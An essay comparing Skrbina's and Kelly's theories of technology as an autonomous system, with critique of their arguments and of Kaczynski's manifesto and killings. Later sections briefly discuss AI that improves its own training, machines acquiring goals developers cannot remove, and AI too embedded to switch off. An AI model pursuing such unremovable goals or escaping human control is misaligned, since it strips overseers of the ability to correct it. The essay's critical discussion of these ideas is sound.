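# David Skrbina and Kevin Kelly on technology as a self-directing system

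## Who are Skrbina and Kelly, and what is Kelly's technium?

David Skrbina and Kevin Kelly are American writers who describe technology in nearly the same way but reach opposite judgments of it. Both hold that human inventions form one connected system, that this system develops in its own direction, and that people steer it much less than they think. Kelly concludes that its growth does people slightly more good than harm and that they should help it along. Skrbina concludes that the system damages people and nature and that people should roll it back.

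Skrbina taught philosophy at the University of Michigan, Dearborn, from 2003 to 2018. In *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015), his main book on the subject, he describes human technology as part of a single process, the pantechnikon, through which the universe builds order at every scale. Kelly came to the subject from journalism. He dropped out of college, traveled around Asia for most of a decade, and edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. He was then founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired* until 1999, according to a profile on the Tom Peters website. He sets out his views most fully in *What Technology Wants* (2010), much of which he worked out on a blog called The Technium. The manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs, had some influence on both men.

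### The autonomy thesis

In the everyday view, tools are neutral. A person can use a hammer to build a house or break a skull, and people decide which hammers to make. Scholars have a related but more careful view, called the social construction of technology, which holds that people and social processes determine which technologies arise and what they become.

The autonomy thesis is the claim that technology develops by its own rules and needs, largely outside human control. It usually appears alongside technological determinism, the claim that technology, more than human choice, determines how society develops. The first claim could be true without the second, since technology could in principle follow its own rules and leave family life or politics much as they were. Kelly more or less accepts both. In *Ordained-Becoming* (2009), a long blog post, he calls his case an argument for technological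 determinism.

The idea goes back at least to 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, when the English writer Samuel Butler published a short article called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. Butler proposed that machines form a mechanical kingdom alongside the animal and vegetable ones, that they evolve much faster than animals do, and that people, who feed and repair machines and build new ones, are becoming their servants. He recommended destroying all machines. It is hard to tell how serious he was.

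The French thinker Jacques Ellul seriously held that technology directs itself, and he explained how. His *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964) is about "technique", his term for every method that people have rationally worked out for the sake of efficiency, in administration and propaganda as much as in factories. Once a more efficient method exists, whoever declines it tends to lose to whoever adopts it, so people have little real choice. Each technique also creates problems that require further techniques. Technique as a whole grows through countless small contributions that nobody directs, so Ellul's account doesn't require a machine with a mind or a conspiracy of engineers.

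### What the technium includes

Kelly thought "technology" was too small a word because it can also mean a single method or device. He coined "technium" for the whole interconnected system of human inventions, including law, art, philosophical concepts and social institutions. He argues that *Hamlet* belongs in it because a thousand lines of English, like a thousand lines of computer code, which plainly count as technology, can change behaviour, alter events and make later inventions possible. He also includes the patent system itself, whereas the things people patent are individual technologies.

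Kelly prefers "technium" to "culture" because "culture" leaves out the way inventions generate more inventions. For example, saws cut the handles of hammers, which are used in turn to pound the blades of saws. In a Carnegie Council talk on the day the book came out, he held up his phone and guessed that it needed about a thousand other technologies to exist. He also decides against the French word *technique* because he thinks it fails to capture a self-reinforcing system of creation. This is a little unfair to Ellul, who made self-augmentation one of the defining features of technique.

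Kelly's broad definition of the technium creates a problem that he does not discuss. If the technium includes laws, then it includes a law that bans a pesticide, along with any other means by which people might restrain a machine. That makes it hard to say what human control of the system from outside would look like, and so hard to test whether people have it.

Kelly treats autonomy as a matter of degree and lists five marks of it: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of one's own goals, and self-improvement. He grants that no technological system shows all five, but says many show one or two. Communication networks can repair themselves, and computer viruses reproduce. He is less convincing when he looks for a self in the network as a whole. He reports that engineers cannot trace the source of a few percent of the altered bits in global traffic, and he takes this to mean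 that the whole system originates them. A more ordinary explanation is that they are errors of unknown origin. He adds that the flow of messages has come to resemble the patterns of self-organized systems, but concedes that this proves nothing.

### A kingdom of life, with wants

In *The Seventh Kingdom*, another of the blog posts, Kelly starts from the six kingdoms into which many biologists sort living things: two of bacteria-like organisms, then protists, fungi, plants and animals. He says a termite mound extends the termite's body because the termite's genes carry the plan for it. Human tools extend human bodies in a similar way, but their plans come from minds. The products of those minds change over time much as life has, from simple to complex and from general to specialized. Kelly therefore adds the technium as a seventh kingdom, branching off from the human animal.

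The technium does not fit Kelly's own definition of a kingdom as a group whose members share a biochemical process and a genetic makeup, since a hammer and a sonnet share neither. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007), a talk for the online magazine Edge, he also observed that technologies differ greatly from species because they almost never go extinct. His example was the roughly five thousand American hobbyists who still chip about a million stone arrowheads a year. The kingdom is therefore an analogy, and Cooperman (2023), in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, reasonably calls the claim that technology is organic his biggest leap. She finds that his ideas "hollow out" when pushed too far, though she values them as jolts to thinking.

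Kelly says that the technium "wants" things, but he does not think it is conscious. He uses the word as one might say that a plant wants light, meaning that it leans towards light without being aware of it. The technium leans towards complexity, diversity, specialization and about nine other qualities, and it tends to keep itself going. His favourite illustration is PR2, a research robot that could find a power socket and plug itself in, going round Kelly if he stood in its path. But programmers gave PR2 that goal, so the robot shows only that a thing without a mind can pursue an end. It is not evidence that the sum of all inventions has ends that nobody gave it. Kelly also sometimes uses "wants" to mean "needs", as when he says that the technium wants clean water because chip factories use it.

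### The evidence for inevitability

In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), Kelly acknowledges that inevitability is hard to prove, because one would have to rerun history and get the same inventions in roughly the same order. He offers three kinds of evidence instead: growth curves that hold steady whatever people do, similar orders of invention on continents that had no contact, and inventions that several people made independently.

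Kelly relies mainly on cases of independent invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 percent believed that someone else had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 percent said three times or more. The psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and found that the number of finders per case followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of making the same discovery. Kelly infers that inventors are interchangeable and that their success is partly luck.

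That seems right for inventors, but the Poisson pattern weakens the larger claim of inevitability. If the average number of finders per possible discovery is *m*, then a fraction *e*^(−*m*) of possible discoveries has no finder in the period. With an average of one finder each, that is 37 percent. Most people would not call a process inevitable if it misses a third of what is available, even if somebody finds the missed items later. Kelly answers a related worry, that the famous coincidences might be a small and lucky sample, by saying that most multiples go unreported. Some surely do, but this answer also makes the claim very difficult to refute.

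Kelly's best example also shows the limit of his argument. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, working in secrecy, each derived the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Four of the teams treated it only as theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. Kelly himself concludes that the abstract formula was inevitable, but that what people did with it mattered more. Someone who believes technology is socially constructed could accept all of his examples and argue that the interesting part is what happens after the discovery.

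To compare the continents, Kelly used a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. The orders in which they appeared had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.85 when he added the Americas. Some of this similarity is inevitable, since weaving requires thread, though Kelly notes that pottery also precedes metalwork every time, for no obvious reason. The catalogue covers only innovations that recurred, so it cannot show how many did not. Kelly also cites the absence of the wheel from the Americas, except on toys, to show that the continents developed independently, but the toys also show that people there had the idea and for whatever reason did not build carts.

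Kelly discusses growth curves more briefly. Gordon Moore, who noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and the engineer Carver Mead both thought that chipmakers kept to the trend because they believed in it. Kelly replied at the Carnegie Council that computing power was climbing along the same kind of curve before anyone had noticed one. He added that silicon chips in Stalin's Russia would probably have followed it too, though this can't be tested.

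Kelly's view rests on an argument from biology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that if one replayed the history of life, chance would produce different creatures each time. Kelly sides with Simon Conway Morris, whose fossil work Gould had relied on and who later came to the opposite view. The evidence is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same design. Camera-like eyes evolved six times, flapping wings in birds, bats and pterosaurs, and echolocation four times. Kelly reasons that if evolution keeps producing the same few forms, and technology continues evolution by other means, then technology should converge too. The biology is respectable, though biologists still argue over how far convergence goes. The step to technology is weak, because lineages converge when natural selection keeps favouring the same solutions, and in technology it is largely people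 who do the selecting, by buying, funding and forbidding things.

### What Kelly leaves to choice

Kelly partly concedes this. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent* (2009) he names three forces that shape technology: physics together with the tendencies of complex systems, the accumulated weight of past inventions, and human free will. Free will occupies the place that natural selection has in his parallel diagram of biological evolution. He gives it this large role even though, in the book, he suspects it may be the weakest influence on the technium.

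Kelly considers broad kinds of technology inevitable, such as the telephone, but not specific versions, such as the iPhone. He also thinks electrification was inevitable, but that people could choose its voltage, ownership and patent rules, and that those early choices shaped what they later built on it. The picturephone is harder for him to classify. AT&T showed one at the 1964 World's Fair, sold it to about 500 subscribers and gave up. Decades later, Kelly was making free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, and he still could not decide whether the picturephone had been inevitable.

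To distinguish what is fixed in technology's future from what is open, Kelly proposes checking a technology against his dozen long-term trends. He considers it more inevitable the more of them it advances. Since he drew those trends from what has lasted so far, people who use the check may learn only that technologies resembling past successes will succeed. Dylan Tweney, writing about one of Kelly's talks, complained that Kelly gave people little way to choose a future or even to judge whether it was good.

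Kelly's advice for individuals is more usable. He suggests keeping few technologies in your own life but as many as possible available. When he wrote the book, he had no smartphone or laptop, and his children had grown up without television. His model of selectiveness is the Amish, the Christian farming communities best known for refusing cars. He cycled through their farmland in his twenties and envied their contentment, and he devotes a chapter to them. They take up some new tools and turn down others, and most of their young people stay. But he also uses them as a warning and would not live that way himself. He told the Carnegie Council that an Amish girl will be a housewife and mother, and that an Amish boy will not become a mathematician.

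Kelly distrusts society-wide bans and prefers to find the right use for each technology. DDT did great damage when farmers sprayed it over millions of acres of cotton, but it saves lives when people spray it around houses to prevent malaria. In Noahpinion's interview *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist* (2023), he said people can steer technology through everyday use, through regulation once there is real evidence of harm, and through new inventions that fix the faults of old ones. He said all three require engaging with the technology first.

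### The small surplus

Kelly is less optimistic about technology than his reputation suggests. He agrees with critics that each invention creates nearly as many problems as it solves. But he told the Carnegie Council that even a new technology people can use equally well for good or harm gives them a choice they did not have before. In his view, that choice is a tiny net gain, perhaps a tenth of a percent a year, which compounds over centuries into civilization.

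Kelly's figure for the yearly gain varies. In *Protopia*, a July 2026 essay named after his word for a future slightly better than the present, he puts it at one or two percent. Over the 300 years he likes to point to, a yearly gain of a tenth of a percent compounds to about 35 percent, one percent to a twentyfold gain, and two percent to nearly four-hundredfold. Nobody has measured any of these gains, and it is not clear what units one would use.

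Kelly's argument depends on the premise that more choice is good in itself. His main evidence is migration. When he wrote the book, about a million people a week were leaving the countryside for cities, many of them for slums, and he says they nearly always give opportunity as their reason. This is serious evidence, and harder to dismiss than the percentages. But it does not settle whether everyone ends up with more options, because one person's choice can take away another's. Kelly himself borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which reindeer herders in Lapland chose snowmobiles over dogsleds but neither chose nor foresaw how far this would remake the society their traditions depended on.

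A positive average can also include disasters. In the 2026 essay, Kelly accepts that more powerful inventions bring more powerful problems and that AI will bring the greatest problems yet. He also accepts that the compounding works only if nothing on the scale of a nuclear war interrupts it, and he asks for institutions to prevent such interruptions. Because the surplus is only one percent, those institutions have little room to fail.

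Kelly's recent essays mostly restate his older account, though they no longer use the word "technium". In *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026), he imagines AI fifty years from now as a superorganism of countless interacting minds, which no company or government can control and whose sudden collapse would be one of the main dangers. His view of the human role has changed. In 2007 he compared the technium to a child whom people must train in good values and then let go, but he now compares managing AI to gardening, with fences, permissions, isolation and "constant intervention".

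## How does Skrbina's pantechnikon differ from the technium?

Kelly's technium consists of things that people have made. Skrbina's pantechnikon includes everything, even stars and trees, and human technology is only its most recent part. He derives this idea from two Greek words, an unusual theory of mind and some physics.

### Techne and logos

The word "technology" joins *techne*, which means making or craft, to *logos*, which can mean word, reason or order. Heraclitus, who wrote around 500 BC, used *logos* for a divine principle that orders the cosmos. The early Stoics took up the idea about two centuries later and saw this principle as both physical and mental. They also saw a kind of craft at work in nature. They believed that a "creative fire", *pyr technikon*, gives the world its structure, as Skrbina told the interviewer Richard Marshall in *metaphysics of technology and panpsychism*.

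Plato and Aristotle mostly applied the word techne to human activities, and Aristotle separated what people make from what nature produces. Skrbina thinks they missed techne's wider scope because they lived with little technology and because Greek thinkers considered manual craft beneath them. The first reason is doubtful, since Heraclitus had no more technology than Aristotle did.

Skrbina sides with Heraclitus and the Stoics. His central argument starts from the claim that whatever comes into being is a creation, and all creation is techne. Everything also has some order in it, and therefore some logos. So reality as a whole is techne-logos, or technology in the original sense of the word, and the universe is a pantechnikon. He considers it a bias that people put their own products in a separate class.

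The first step of the argument is the weak one. Saying that something *creates* a snowflake as a potter creates a bowl claims much more than that snowflakes come into being, and the argument works only if "creation" means the same thing throughout. The difficulty is plainer in the opening chapter of Skrbina's *The Metaphysics of Technology*, where he defines technology as "mindful creation". By that definition, a snowflake is technology only if there is a mind behind it or in it.

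### Mind in all things

Skrbina accepts this consequence. He is a panpsychist, someone who believes that mind is present to some degree in all things. In his strong version of the view, every object and every collection of objects has some sort of experience. His main argument is that mind would otherwise have had to appear, at some moment, out of matter that had none. He asked Marshall to imagine two animals with no mental life giving birth to the first creature that experienced anything, or a human embryo acquiring a mind at exactly 85,421 cells. He finds both ideas absurd and concludes that mind was there from the start and grew by degrees.

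The lack of a sharp line between things with minds and things without them doesn't prove that everything has a mind. Nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, yet some men are bald and others are not. Panpsychists also have to explain how tiny minds combine into a single large one. Skrbina admits that this is the most important objection to his view, but he thinks it calls for more detail and doesn't threaten the theory.

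If Skrbina is right that everything has a mind of some sort, then all making is mindful to some extent, which fills the gap in his argument about creation. But on his view a heap of gravel has a mind of some sort, just as the internet does, since both are collections of objects. Having a mind therefore can't by itself explain why technology should have a direction when gravel has none.

### Order as a law of nature

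Skrbina uses physics to explain the direction. He says that as the universe expands, a temperature difference opens up between matter and radiation, which works like a heat engine and drives the growth of complexity. Where energy is plentiful, matter settles into dissipative structures, patterns such as whirlpools and hurricanes that last only while energy flows through them. Atoms came first, then stars, heavy elements, planets and life. Human tools, which capture and redirect energy, are the newest of these structures.

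Skrbina concludes that the universe "strives for order". He treats technology as a law of nature on a par with gravity and thermodynamics, independent of human agency. People are physical beings, so the law works through them too, and they cannot help advancing technology.

Much of Skrbina's physics is standard. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder increases, and a hurricane or a living cell keeps its own order by producing more disorder around it. But Skrbina concludes that order prevails in the long run, while most cosmologists expect the reverse. So does Kelly, who tells nearly the same cosmic story but told his Carnegie Council audience that the universe is running down everywhere except in a few pockets. The comparison with gravity also makes the theory seem stronger than it is, because physicists can use gravity to calculate where a ball will land, but nobody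 can use a law of growing order to calculate which machines people will build, or when.

### The anthropogenic and autogenic phases

Skrbina divides the history of human technology into two phases. The anthropogenic phase began when people learned to control fire and make simple tools, and it lasted until about 1200, which he treats as the beginning of the Renaissance, though most historians date it a century or more later. Tools in this phase served human purposes and helped societies flourish. In the second phase, the autogenic, technology will develop itself and serve its own purposes. Skrbina expects self-aware computers, nanomachines and engineered organisms that improve and evolve on their own, with people as their servants and raw material.

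He thinks this second phase is close but has not fully arrived, so about eight centuries belong clearly to neither phase. In a 2019 interview with physicist Stephen Hsu, he put the turning point later, saying the system took on a life of its own once the Industrial Revolution gave people new sources of energy. He also called technology only "semi-autonomous" at present, saying it develops by its own rules but people also have a controlling role.

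That is much milder than the comparison with gravity. The two statements are compatible if the law sets the general direction while people keep some control over pace and detail, at least until the autogenic phase. But for the present, this reading is close to Kelly's view that only broad kinds of technology are inevitable, not particular versions.

Recent work in AI supports one half of Skrbina's forecast, since technology did some of the work of developing technology. According to the futurist John Smart, OpenAI confirmed on 5 February 2026 that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex had debugged its own training and contributed a good deal to its own design. Smart takes this as the arrival of recursive self-improvement, in which machines help build better machines, which then do the same.

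The other half is about purposes, and the episode provides little evidence about those. OpenAI had set up the training and wanted it to succeed, so a model that fixed it was serving OpenAI's purpose, whatever else may have been happening inside the model. AI systems could do all AI research and still be doing it for somebody. Better evidence for an autogenic phase would be a machine that kept pursuing a goal its developers had not chosen and could not remove.

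In comments from the same year, after rereading his 1994 book *Out of Control*, Kelly called neural networks the prime example of a bottom-up, decentralized system, as Boing Boing reports in *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*. Engineers design the training of such a network but do not write the rules it ends up following, which is a reason to think machines could acquire aims nobody intended. Kelly, however, offers the example as confirmation of his old thesis about emergence.

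### The two accounts side by side

| | Kelly's technium | Skrbina's pantechnikon |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All human inventions, including laws and art | The whole universe, with human technology as one part |
| Source of direction | Self-organization, going back to the Big Bang | Techne-logos, a universal ordering principle |
| Mind | Not conscious so far; it leans, as a plant leans towards light | Some degree of mind in everything |
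| Human choice | Open for particular versions, not for broad kinds | People can resist for a time but have no ultimate control |
| Human interests | A slight gain on average, through more choices | Technology served people in the past and increasingly uses them |

The accounts are closer on the first three points than the table suggests. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on The Technium, Kelly describes a single force that runs from the first particles through stars and life to human invention. He calls it extropy, the opposite of entropy. So he also has something very like a pantechnikon, but he uses a separate word, "technium", for the part that people made. He comes close to panpsychism when he argues that very small things can want, citing the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that even a quantum particle makes a sort of choice when it decays.

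Kelly has a better explanation of why complexity accumulates. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's fable of two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One adds a part at a time, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, so an interruption undoes very little work. If each part carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption, the first watchmaker needs thousands of times as long. Kelly puts the chance at one in ten, in which case the first watchmaker would effectively never finish. Stable groups act as a ratchet, and Kelly thinks atoms, cells and inventions all build up this way, with no need for a cosmic intelligence to guide them.

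He also cites a computer simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, which combined simple logic circuits at random and kept the useful ones as parts for later circuits. It eventually produced a circuit that adds eight-bit numbers. Arthur put the odds of getting one in a single step at one in 10^177,554. The simulation is an impressive demonstration of the ratchet, and shows how inventions can build on one another once somebody has needs for them to meet. It doesn't show that the inventions supply those needs, because Arthur specified beforehand which functions counted as useful.

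### Why growing order settles neither case

Both men base their judgments of technology on the growth of order. Kelly argues that a force that builds galaxies, life and minds could not be neutral, and that it now carries people towards more options and more freedom. Skrbina told Marshall that people "get swamped" as evolution builds higher layers of complexity through them.

The shared premise supports neither view. A force that produced everything produced cholera as well as dolphins, so its past products don't show whether the next one will be good for anyone in particular. The historian David Nye, who reviewed Kelly's book in American Scientist (2011), said one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to dominate people or get rid of them, and asked why anyone should assume that it is benign.

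In some of Kelly's own examples of self-organization, the parts fare rather badly. A beehive keeps itself warm, remembers where the nectar is for longer than any bee can, and outlives its workers, but every bee except the queen is sterile. Algae in a warm pond organize it by poisoning the other plants, and the resulting loss of oxygen helps the algae spread. To find out whether people are more like the queen, the workers or the poisoned plants, we have to look at people, because we can't infer the answer from the cosmology.

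The same applies to a measure of progress that Kelly offered at the Carnegie Council, the energy that flows through each gram of a thing per second. He said this rises from galaxies to stars, sunflowers, animals, jet engines and computer chips. An exploding stick of dynamite would have a higher energy flow per gram than any of these.

Skrbina has the same difficulty in reverse. If all creation is techne, then the growth of a child's brain and the writing of a symphony are techne too, so techne as such cannot be what harms people. Each man bases his verdict on a further premise about human beings. Skrbina thinks they evolved for much simpler technology, and Kelly thinks they do better with more choices.

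### Does technology have a direction at all?

Most historians of technology would stop the argument earlier. Nye reports that they would say, almost unanimously, that technology has no wants, and that a tool is an inert object until people decide whether and how to use it. As an answer to Kelly this partly misses, because Kelly means only that technology has tendencies. (He even quotes Nye, with approval, on the way a new tool suggests further uses for itself.)

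Nye's counterexamples are harder to dismiss. Japan, for example, adopted European guns in the sixteenth century and then largely gave them up for about two hundred years. Kelly calls this case a rare exception to a statistical trend. But he also notes that the government could centralize gunmaking, the country was closed to outsiders, the Japanese fought only among themselves, and guns returned when an American fleet arrived. This suggests that guns are hard to refuse mainly when a rival has them, which Ellul's point about competition explains well enough without any cosmic tendency.

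Nye also complains that the technium includes almost everything and so defines nothing. This objection applies much more strongly to the pantechnikon. If a supernova and a tax code are both technology, we learn nothing about something by calling it technology, and a critic of technology in this sense would also have to object to natural things such as trees.

Social constructivists make a more detailed case. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes that technological determinism swept the humanities after the Second World War, but that scholars have since largely abandoned it. In *Questioning Technology*, he expects people to free themselves from the idea that machines have imperatives of their own, much as they freed themselves from a similar idea about the economy.

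Kelly unintentionally supplies some evidence for this side. To argue that devices have politics built into them, he reports that Charles Steinmetz, the leading scientist at General Electric in its early decades, expected a national electrical grid to bring socialism. He also quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that relying safely on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. But the United States stayed capitalist after building its grid, and France still holds free elections after decades of drawing most of its electricity from reactors.

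A more moderate school, the social shaping of technology, holds that people and technologies influence each other and that people can learn to limit the harm. Skrbina rejects both schools because he thinks scholars who concentrate on the human role miss the larger metaphysical context, in which people are themselves a kind of technology. Kelly agrees that people are a kind of technology and calls humans "tools disguised as animals".

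I don't think this answer works, because it proves too much.

If people are technology, then every human decision is also technology's decision, and the claim that technology has escaped human control loses its meaning. The answer also fits badly with what Skrbina told Hsu, that governments and militaries are chiefly responsible for pushing technology forward, a claim that a sociologist could also make.

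Skrbina also replies that analytic philosophers think about technology in a technological way, by breaking it down into separate devices, and so they are bound to find a set of neutral tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives a different account, in which critics such as Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger tended to treat technology as a single black box, and analytic philosophers since the 1960s have tried to open it by studying what engineers do.

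Skrbina is right that someone who examines only individual devices could miss a pattern across them. Philosophers may also have dropped the subject too soon. *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, a paper that grew out of a 2018 conference in Beijing, argues that philosophers have neglected determinism because they thought they had already dealt with it. But if Skrbina attributes every analytic objection to a technological mindset, he has no way to find out that he is wrong.

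A dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a less dramatic explanation of why technology seems out of control. Society can steer a technology most easily at the start, when nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because so many people have invested in it and built their lives around it. Kelly's example of electrification fits this well, because he says American standards for voltage and frequency have not changed since 1900.

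Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger and the American philosopher Albert Borgmann of mysticism about technology. A reviewer of his book replied in 2016 that it is hard to see how a universal, pantheistic techne-logos that drives everything that comes into being escapes the same charge. Skrbina can point out that he restates the Greek logos in terms of energy, structure and complexity. But whirlpools and stars form through ordinary physical causes, and nobody can check what an intelligent ordering principle adds to them.

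This might not trouble Skrbina much, since he openly defends speculation and counts Plato, Spinoza and Leibniz as bold speculators too. Kelly, by contrast, calls extropy measurable, falsifiable and "non-mystical", but he also wrote that a cell phone reveals more of God than a tree frog does, a line that Nye quotes with disapproval.

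## What did each take from Kaczynski, and why do they disagree about freedom?

Ted Kaczynski gave up a post teaching mathematics at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. In 1995 he forced newspapers to publish his 35,000-word manifesto against technology, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. His brother recognized the writing style and told the FBI. Kaczynski died in prison in June 2023, according to DW's *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski dies in prison aged 81* (2023).

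Kelly and Skrbina both think Kaczynski described the technological system accurately. Skrbina also accepts most of his condemnation of it, which Kelly rejects.

### The manifesto's argument

Kaczynski opens and closes with complaints about leftists. The case against technology is in the middle, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Freedom means having control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, such as food, shelter and defence.
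2. A technological society needs large organizations that regulate behaviour closely. When a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average a millionth of a say in it.
3. A new technology arrives as an option, but society then rearranges itself until people have to use it. Nobody had to own a car at first, but then cities spread out and most people could no longer walk to work.
4. Each advance looks desirable by itself, so people accept them one by one, although together they shrink freedom.
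5. The parts of the system depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. Modern medicine, for instance, needs chemistry, computing and a rich economy.
6. Laws and customs that restrain technology break down sooner or later, while technical advances last as long as the civilization does.
7. Reform therefore cannot reconcile freedom with the technological system.

Kaczynski concludes that people must bring the system down. He compares technology to a strong landowner who demands a piece of a weaker neighbour's land, settles for half of it, and comes back later for more.

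Step 5 is too strong. From the late 1980s governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and people kept their refrigerators. Kaczynski allows that society may solve its environmental problems, because the system needs them solved, but he says the system has no such need to preserve freedom. That claim is narrower than step 5, and whether it is true depends on what he means by freedom.

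### What Kelly accepts and where he stops

In February 2009 Kelly published a long essay, *The Unabomber Was Right*, on his blog. Boing Boing (2009) recommended it, then added a passage in which Kelly condemns the bombings, because many commenters had not read that far. The essay later became part of a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, where Kelly says he was "utterly dismayed" to find one of the most astute analyses of the technium in the work of a murderer. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in *What Tech Wants*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

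Kelly agrees with Kaczynski that technology is a self-perpetuating system and that technical necessity drives it. He also accepts step 3. Sewage treatment, vaccination and traffic lights were once optional, and governments now enforce them. Cars spread differently, because each new driver makes life without a car a little harder. Kelly finds it hard to argue with Kaczynski's prediction that people will hand decisions to machines until they depend on them too much to switch them off. To him, autopilots and the software that runs power grids already look like examples of this.

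Kelly grants much of Kaczynski's argument but rejects the claim that technology takes freedom away. He says new technologies close some options but open more, which is the same small surplus he argued for earlier, and his evidence is again mostly migration to cities. He says a clever child in a smoky hut in Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia will do almost anything to reach a city, knowing that it means giving up family support, clean air and a close community.

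Migrants' choices are good evidence on whether a city is better than a poor village, but weaker evidence on whether an industrial world is better than one without industry, because the village they leave is already part of the industrial world and may have been harmed by it. Hanson adds that individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off, as when everyone in an auditorium stands up to see better and no one does. Hanson thinks the gains from technology have outweighed such losses, but Kelly needs to show that they have, and he instead infers it from the choices themselves.

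People have also moved towards less technology. Hsu's podcast co-host brought up Sebastian Junger's book *Tribe*, which describes settlers' children whom Native Americans had captured. After a year or so, many refused to go home, while Native American captives of the settlers always seemed to want to return. These cases are few compared with the billions of people who have moved to cities, and the children may have stayed more for the egalitarian group than for the simple tools. But the cases still count against the idea that people always move towards more technology when they can.

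Kelly also points to Kaczynski's cabin, which had no electricity, running water or toilet. Kaczynski could do as he liked there, but he had few options. Kelly says Kaczynski wrongly believed that great latitude among a few choices was better than modest latitude among many. Kelly contrasts this with his own life, in which he can hear a mathematician lecture one day and hike in Death Valley the next.

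In the same passage Kelly observes that Kaczynski's prison cell was warmer and cleaner than his cabin, with free food and a much better library. He does not claim that Kaczynski was freer in prison, and clearly he wasn't. But a prisoner with a good library may well have more ways to spend an evening than a man alone in a hut, so freedom must depend on more than the number of options.

Kelly also objects that Kaczynski and his sympathizers offer no alternative that anyone would want. He says that people cannot picture a desirable life after civilization, so it will never happen, since "nothing has ever been created without being imagined first." This is an odd claim from Kelly, who thinks the technium as a whole grew without anyone designing it. His better argument is that enemies of civilization write their books on fast computers, and that Kaczynski himself shopped for food and supplies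 in town. But Kaczynski could have cited his own shopping as evidence of how hard the system is to leave.

Kelly's best objection is that a collapse would kill billions, because most people could not feed themselves without modern farming. Kaczynski admitted in an interview that there would be starvation. This is a decisive reason not to want a collapse, and Skrbina proposes a gradual withdrawal partly to avoid one. But the objection also supports Kaczynski's view of freedom, because it shows how completely people depend on the system.

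In 1995 Kelly bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that the world in 2020 would be nowhere near a combination of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The editor who judged the bet ruled on the last day of 2020 that Kelly had won, but called it "a squeaker" (Kelly, 2021, *Concluding our 25-year Bet*).

### Skrbina's letters

Skrbina read Ellul as a student in the 1980s and was a critic of technology before he had heard of Kaczynski. In November 2003, while preparing a course on the philosophy of technology, he wrote to Kaczynski in prison to ask whether his ideas had changed. He told Hsu that a one-page reply came after about two weeks, and a handwritten letter of about twenty pages two weeks after that. Counts of their letters range from over 100 to over 150. The two never met, and Skrbina said from the start that he had no interest in Kaczynski's life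 or trial.

The letters led to a book. After two years without finding an American publisher, Skrbina and Kaczynski brought out a first version with a small Swiss firm in 2008. The revised edition, *Technological Slavery* (2010), contains the manifesto, further essays, and Kaczynski's answers to Skrbina's challenges. Skrbina's introduction is titled *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (2010).

Skrbina's *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015), a later reply to two journalists, reduces Kaczynski's case to four points. People evolved under low-tech conditions, which are their natural state. Modern society is radically different and puts them under unprecedented stress. Things will get much worse, until people either conform to the system's demands or go under. No reform can prevent this. Kaczynski concludes that people should end the system as soon as possible.

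Skrbina's four points differ somewhat from the manifesto's argument. Kaczynski does say that people live under conditions unlike those they evolved in, but his case centers on freedom. Skrbina begins with evolution and stress, and brings in loss of control only in his third point. He calls the logic sound, but all four points could be true and ending the system could still be a mistake, if what followed was worse. The argument needs a further premise comparing the system with what would replace it.

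### The killings, and Moen's criticism

In the 2010 introduction, Skrbina calls Kaczynski's tactics deplorable, says he does not endorse them, and describes the life sentence as just. He wants readers to separate the crimes from the ideas, which he considers much older than Kaczynski.

Skrbina's later remarks are less clear. In the 2015 reply, he again used the word "deplorable", but he compared the three murders with an American helicopter attack that had killed five people in Afghanistan, and asked why only the individual killer causes outrage. It is fair to ask for consistency, and he condemned the helicopter attack too. But he also wrote that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won", meaning that the killings got people to read the manifesto. Relatives of the dead might say they are appalled by the killings themselves.

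In 2019 Hsu asked whether someone who accepts Kaczynski's thesis should also accept that killing was justified. Skrbina answered that "it's an open question, and I guess we don't know yet." He said a utilitarian could in principle defend killing some people to save the planet, but most reasonable thinkers would say that things have not come to that and there is still time to act. He said he knew of nobody who defended the view, but that the case for it could grow stronger as catastrophe came nearer.

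This leaves the question more open than it is, even on utilitarian terms. A utilitarian argument for the killings would require strong evidence that technology is heading for disaster, that killing would prevent it, and that nothing gentler would. The murders met none of these conditions. They brought the manifesto many readers but did nothing to slow technology down.

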